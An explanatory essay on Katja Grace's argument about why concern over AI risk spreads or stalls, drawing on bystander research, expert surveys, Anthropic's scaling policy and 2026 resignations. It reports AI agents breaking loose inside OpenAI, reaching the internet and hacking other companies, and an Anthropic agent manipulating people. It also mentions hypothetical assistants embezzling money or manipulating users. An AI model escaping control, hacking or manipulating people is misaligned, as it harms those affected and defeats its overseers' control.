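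Even when most people in a crowd hold back, someone may still step in. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander tried to calm things down in 91% of them, and each extra bystander raised the odds that somebody would. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in. Even a calming gesture counted as stepping in, and some of the conflicts were only heated arguments. A street quarrel is also much easier to recognize than a risk from future technology. Still, the findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that onlookers usually stop one another from acting.

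### How concern builds, stalls and divides people

Grace writes that instead of staying paralyzed, a group can go through an "escalation of concern". One person asks with mild curiosity whether anybody can smell something. Another sniffs and wonders if it is smoke. Somebody frowns and gets up to look, and somebody else remembers the large amount of dry grass in the next room. At each step people show how worried they are, adjust to one another and perhaps gather more information, until the group settles on concern or calm. Embarrassment distorts this process because people make their first remarks as jokes, which others can laugh at and drop.

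Grace gives two examples from her own life. At about three one morning, her boyfriend asked if she could smell smoke. She could, but she had already checked the house and seen on Twitter that other people smelled it too, so he went back to bed. The smoke came from a distant wildfire. Another time, she was standing in a square in a foreign city with some colleagues when they heard an extremely loud bang. They remarked on it, joked about bombs and changed the subject, but Grace stayed worried and secretly looked for news on her phone.

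Grace thinks the jokes in the second case tested the group's concern and lowered it, because the only response was more jokes. But the case is also a good example of pluralistic ignorance. The conversation ended calmly while at least one person was still worried, and because she hid her search, nobody else could learn from it.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that shows how escalation can produce either result. Grace doesn't use it, but it fits her account well. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before they will. Suppose ten people are in a smoky room and their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 leaves unprompted, then the person with threshold 1 follows, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are outside. If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first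 person would still leave, but the other nine would stay, because each of them needs at least two others to leave first.

The average thresholds in the two rooms are almost the same, at 4.5 and 4.6. An observer would think one group was alert and the other paralysed, although only one person's threshold differs, and only slightly. The difference between Yudkowsky's and Grace's pictures may therefore depend less on views of human nature than on whether there is a gap in the thresholds near the start of the chain. Talking helps to close such gaps, because a person who would never be second to leave may be willing to be second to mention a smell.

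Experiments support the idea that people who act make it easier for others to follow. Direct replications of the smoke experiment are hard to find, but *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments* reports a related test in which people heard a building fire alarm. Compared with a control group, people were less likely to leave if they were with a passive bystander and more likely to leave if the bystander was active. The passive bystander had less influence in virtual reality than in a real room, while the active bystander had about the same influence in both.

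Grace thinks this process can split a crowd the size of a society into sides. Those who have left the building and those still inside each start to feel comradeship with their own side and some disdain for the other. People mostly care about criticism from their own community, so once the worried group is big enough, its members get more approval than ridicule for being worried. A conformist can then choose between two groups. Grace imagines a yellow side whose recognized fear is that too many frogs are appearing. Only the rival green side will mock a yellow supporter who expresses great terror of frogs, so the supporter has no reason to play the fear down.

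FORRT describes research on group identity that fits this: who the onlookers are can matter as much as how many there are. When Levine and Crowther showed people footage of a man attacking a woman, women said they would be more likely to step in if they were with other women, and less likely if they were with men.

Sides also explain why so many people advertise their fears on very little evidence, which fear shame alone cannot explain. Grace suspects that the smoke-filled room is no longer a good model by the time somebody is publicly urging others to act, because that person may already lead a group that others can join fairly comfortably. But people who identify with the other side then have a new reason to stay where they are, however much smoke they see.

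None of these accounts shows how much hidden worry about AI there is. One way to find out is to ask people both what they think and what they expect their colleagues to think, as Julian Michael and colleagues did in a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language processing. Only 17% agreed that scaling up existing methods would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field, but respondents had expected 47% to agree. Researchers can misjudge their colleagues' views by a wide margin, then, but this misjudgment was about optimism over a technique, so it is little evidence of whether they conceal fear. In the same survey, 36% thought it plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That is a lot of concern, but it would count as pluralistic ignorance only if the researchers also believed that few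 of their colleagues shared it.

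## What did Grace recommend instead of waiting, and what has happened since?

Grace doesn't think the lack of an alarm is itself a reason to rush into AI safety work, so she first advises people to ask whether they would be embarrassed to express deep concern about AI around the people they currently spend time with. If they would, she thinks they should suspect that their calm comes partly from being around those people, and adjust for it.

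Grace doesn't say how far to adjust, and it is hard to see how she could. Someone who realizes that embarrassment has lowered their estimate of a danger still doesn't know whether the right figure is twice as high or twenty times as high. An estimate may also need to be lowered, since people in an office full of AI safety researchers might be embarrassed to admit they aren't worried.

She also wants people to make it easier for others to speak up, by practising voicing their own slightly embarrassing concerns and by meeting other people's with kindness and curiosity instead of laughter, even when those concerns sound wrong. Beyond this, she lists sixteen remedies, many of them based on how people escape burning buildings. They fall roughly into four kinds.

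| Kind of remedy | Grace's suggestions |
|---|---|
| Going first, and making it easier to follow | Someone willing to bear the embarrassment; visible tolerance; reasons to act that have nothing to do with fear; small discussion groups; raising a worry with one person and then with more; new framings; shifts in what is respectable to say; letting the issue acquire sides |
| Citable evidence | Facts that a worried person can point to; a somewhat stronger case that the time for concern is now |
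| Rules and authority | Authorities who enforce caution; "fire wardens"; policies written far from the scene; setting one conformist habit against another |
| Purpose-built alarms | A public measure that triggers particular precautions; a personal trigger chosen in advance |

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, drafted a summary of the essay for it. He took Grace's main point to be that Yudkowsky's picture is too all-or-nothing, and that whether an alarm exists therefore doesn't matter much. He enjoyed the essay and saw much of his own work as the kind of gradual remedy she describes, though he thought of it as producing better evidence and fitting arguments to their audience. He added that he might now look for ways to reduce fear shame instead. His response suggests that parts of Grace's list describe what people in the field were already doing, and that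 the list's newer contribution was to treat embarrassment as a problem to work on directly.

### Going first

Grace guesses that the step from nobody acting on a concern to one person acting on it is often especially helpful, and she looks for ways to make that step smaller. If an alarm rang in a hundred rooms of five people instead of one auditorium, some groups would probably leave, and other groups might see them go. Someone running an event where people may be afraid to dissent could have them discuss the question in pairs, then in small groups, before anyone speaks to the whole room.

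Another solution is for many people to speak up at the same time. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In an introductory note, the center acknowledged that people can find it hard to voice concern about the worst risks, and said that one aim of the statement was to create common knowledge of how many experts shared that concern.

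So the organizers tried to build something close to a fire alarm in Yudkowsky's sense. They made the worry much more respectable. But their sentence didn't name any action, and the heads of the three companies could sign it and keep building AI. Attention also faded. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (March 2026) recalled the warnings of a few years earlier and concluded that "we moved on" to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties.

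Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argued for individual boldness in a 2025 post, "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger". He said that listeners take their cue from the speaker, so they will treat the danger as shameful if people seem ashamed of believing in it, and are more likely to take it seriously if people present it plainly as a serious problem. This is close to Grace's advice, though Soares is on Yudkowsky's side of the argument. He relied mostly on his own experience of such conversations, which can't show how often boldness backfires.

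A much larger test came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. That financial sacrifice makes it harder to dismiss his warning as advertising for the power of Anthropic's products.

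Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, publicly replied that Coxon was correct. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that Hubinger also conceded that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Two more of the company's safety researchers backed Coxon's account. All three could presumably have said the same thing a week earlier, so their replies look like the effect Grace hoped a first mover would have.

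Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four resignations or mass statements since 2023 that came before Coxon's. Jan Leike's very similar message on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril", made when he left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about one million in two days. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing AI development.

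Lichtenberg attributes this to a change in the audience. Early in 2026 American opinion turned against data centres, and in a later Reuters/Ipsos poll 77% of respondents worried that electricity rates would rise. This resembles Grace's idea that people act more readily when they have a reason unrelated to fear. A voter angry about an electricity bill can support limits on AI without seeming afraid of AI.

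He also offers a less flattering explanation, the "availability cascade" described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right. It is also a poor guide to how many of those who saw his posts changed their minds.

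Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon had not answered the most essential question of what anyone should do about it. Passengers in the Newcastle metro experiment had a similar problem when they heard a bell but no instructions.

### Evidence that people can cite

Grace thinks it is easier to ask "have you seen GPT-3 though?", referring to OpenAI's 2020 language model, than to say that AI seems scary, because the question leads others to judge the evidence rather than the speaker. Surveys of experts also give people evidence to cite, and she offers her own as an example.

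AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading machine learning conferences how likely advanced AI is to have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. Grace took this to mean that most of them "agree that there is a serious risk". A reader objected that giving a danger a 5% chance is not the same as regarding it as serious.

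The reader is right about the wording. A median of 5% means only that about half the respondents gave at least that figure, and people can write down a small probability without changing what they do. In the same surveys, a more useful figure is the share who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. It rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, and was about the same a year later. Researchers' median estimate of the danger had not changed, but many more of them were willing to say that somebody should work on it. The rise is consistent with the subject having become less embarrassing, but worry about nearer harms such as misinformation could also explain it.

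Citable numbers can also become less accurate as people repeat them. In a March 2023 article in the New York Times, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and two co-authors wrote that half of more than 700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar disaster from AI. The 10% figure was the median answer to one version of the question, which only about 160 of the researchers had answered.

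In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This result is harder to dismiss than a probability estimate because it shows what the researchers think their own profession should do.

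### Rules, wardens and alarms built on purpose

Grace's remaining remedies settle the decision before the moment of danger, as a school's evacuation rule does. For AI, she imagines a company appointing someone to oversee safety analyses, with the power to order a project stopped. Like a fire warden, this person would arrive with "a megaphone and a yellow vest".

She also points out that people built fire alarms and taught one another what they mean. The news that Stephen Hawking considers AI a problem is therefore more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, she writes, because someone else has taken responsibility for the judgement. She suggests that anyone who thinks the lack of an alarm for AGI is a serious problem should consider making one. They would choose measurable benchmarks before anybody has a stake in the result, get respected authorities to agree on what the benchmarks mean and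 what precautions should follow, and then keep publishing how far away they are. She jokes that alarms could blare from every building when GPT-7 arrives, until the responsible authorities have checked that it is safe.

Anthropic built something like this in 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy named dangerous capabilities in advance and tied stricter safeguards to each. One was the ability to substantially help someone with only basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. In May 2025 the company tested Claude Opus 4 by having people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it applied the next level of safeguards, adding filters to block dangerous answers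 about such weapons and tightening security against theft of the model.

The alarm worked as Grace had hoped. Although the evidence was ambiguous, the company took a burdensome precaution because it had already decided what to do in such a case. But the precaution let the release go ahead. The policy also contained a harder promise, to pause if a model became too dangerous for the available safeguards. Anthropic withdrew that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that a company that stopped alone would just leave the lead to less careful rivals. The new version relies largely on published risk reports and safety goals instead. More recently, Huamani reports, the company has said it is acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

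Grace had wanted authority to come from outside the paralyzed group. Here, the people who set the alarm were also the people it would inconvenience, and they could change it when obeying it became harder. They also faced competition, unlike a dean who writes the evacuation rule for a dormitory.

Many other measures have no precaution attached. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, is the kind of objective benchmark Grace recommends. When its hardest tier appeared in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch had built it to measure progress, and no agreed precaution depended on the score.

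### Has an alarm sounded?

Soon after Grace's essay, a writer on LessWrong listed ways an alarm for AI might come about. The writer defined an alarm as something that would make 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian did at the time. Christian had published a measured book on the alignment problem in 2020. The definition is easier to check than Yudkowsky's, but it leaves out whether researchers know that their colleagues are worried too.

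The most likely trigger on the list was a series of spectacular misdeeds by AI assistants, such as embezzling money or manipulating their users. The author gave this a 30% chance of causing an alarm and another 30% chance of getting plenty of publicity without causing one. A steady hardening of expert opinion got 15%. The author declined to defend any of these numbers.

Late in 2024 a reader reviewed the list and found that several scenarios had nearly happened, but most of the dramatic ones had not. The reader saw "warning shots of warning shots" and thought the connection between warnings and responses looked fairly random. The possible exception was the spring of 2023, when Hinton resigned from Google, an open letter called for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety released its statement, all within about two months.

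The misdeeds came in 2026. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, reaching the internet, and hacking other companies by July. In a similar incident at Anthropic, an agent manipulated people. Both companies paused some of their testing while they added safeguards. These events affected some people in a way arguments had not. The forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes one such reaction, and also accuses OpenAI of disclosing things only when outsiders forced it to.

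If any event so far deserved to be an alarm, this was a good candidate. It came with resignations, a mass letter from staff and a bill in Congress, but it didn't settle the matter. On 14 September, six days after Coxon's post, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Sandle's survey doesn't show that researchers have passed the 90% mark, but it doesn't rule it out, since someone can be more worried than Christian was and still oppose a slowdown.

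Yudkowsky has not waited for his views to become respectable. The book he wrote with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a bestseller in September 2025 and got a reception that would have been hard to imagine in 2017. Yudkowsky and colleagues note that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and that a congressman held it up in the chambers of Congress.

### More concern, but little agreement

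Yudkowsky had expected sceptics to keep pointing out that AI couldn't hold a sensible conversation or write research papers. It now does both, so sceptics have had to find other arguments. The public has also become uneasy. An AP-NORC poll in October 2026 found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast.

Opinion has risen unevenly. 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives careers advice, describes how forecasts of imminent AGI became popular after OpenAI's first reasoning models in late 2024, fell out of favour during 2025, and suddenly became popular again in early 2026. It observes that AI kept getting a bit more useful every month throughout this period. Opinion fluctuated much more than progress did, which is hard to explain if concern simply follows the evidence.

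Experts still disagree about dates. In November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AI would outperform highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050. Some of this gap exists because Legg's milestone is easier to reach, and the panel also answered before the events of the summer.

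But people who disagree about dates can now agree about what to do. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at over 50% and fellow forecaster Ege Erdil put it at around 20%, but they agreed that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan. Yudkowsky made much the same point with his alien ship. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano goes further. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he sees a 50% chance of disaster if development continues at full speed, and wants to pause progress on the most advanced algorithms until security and alignment catch up.

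American politicians have divided too, though not strictly by party. Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence, and Newsweek reported in December that he had called AI a national emergency. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell" after Coxon's post, and by Lichtenberg's account the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict data centres. Trump's position has shifted. Reuters quoted him in early November as saying "I don't mind guardrails", but two weeks later, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation".
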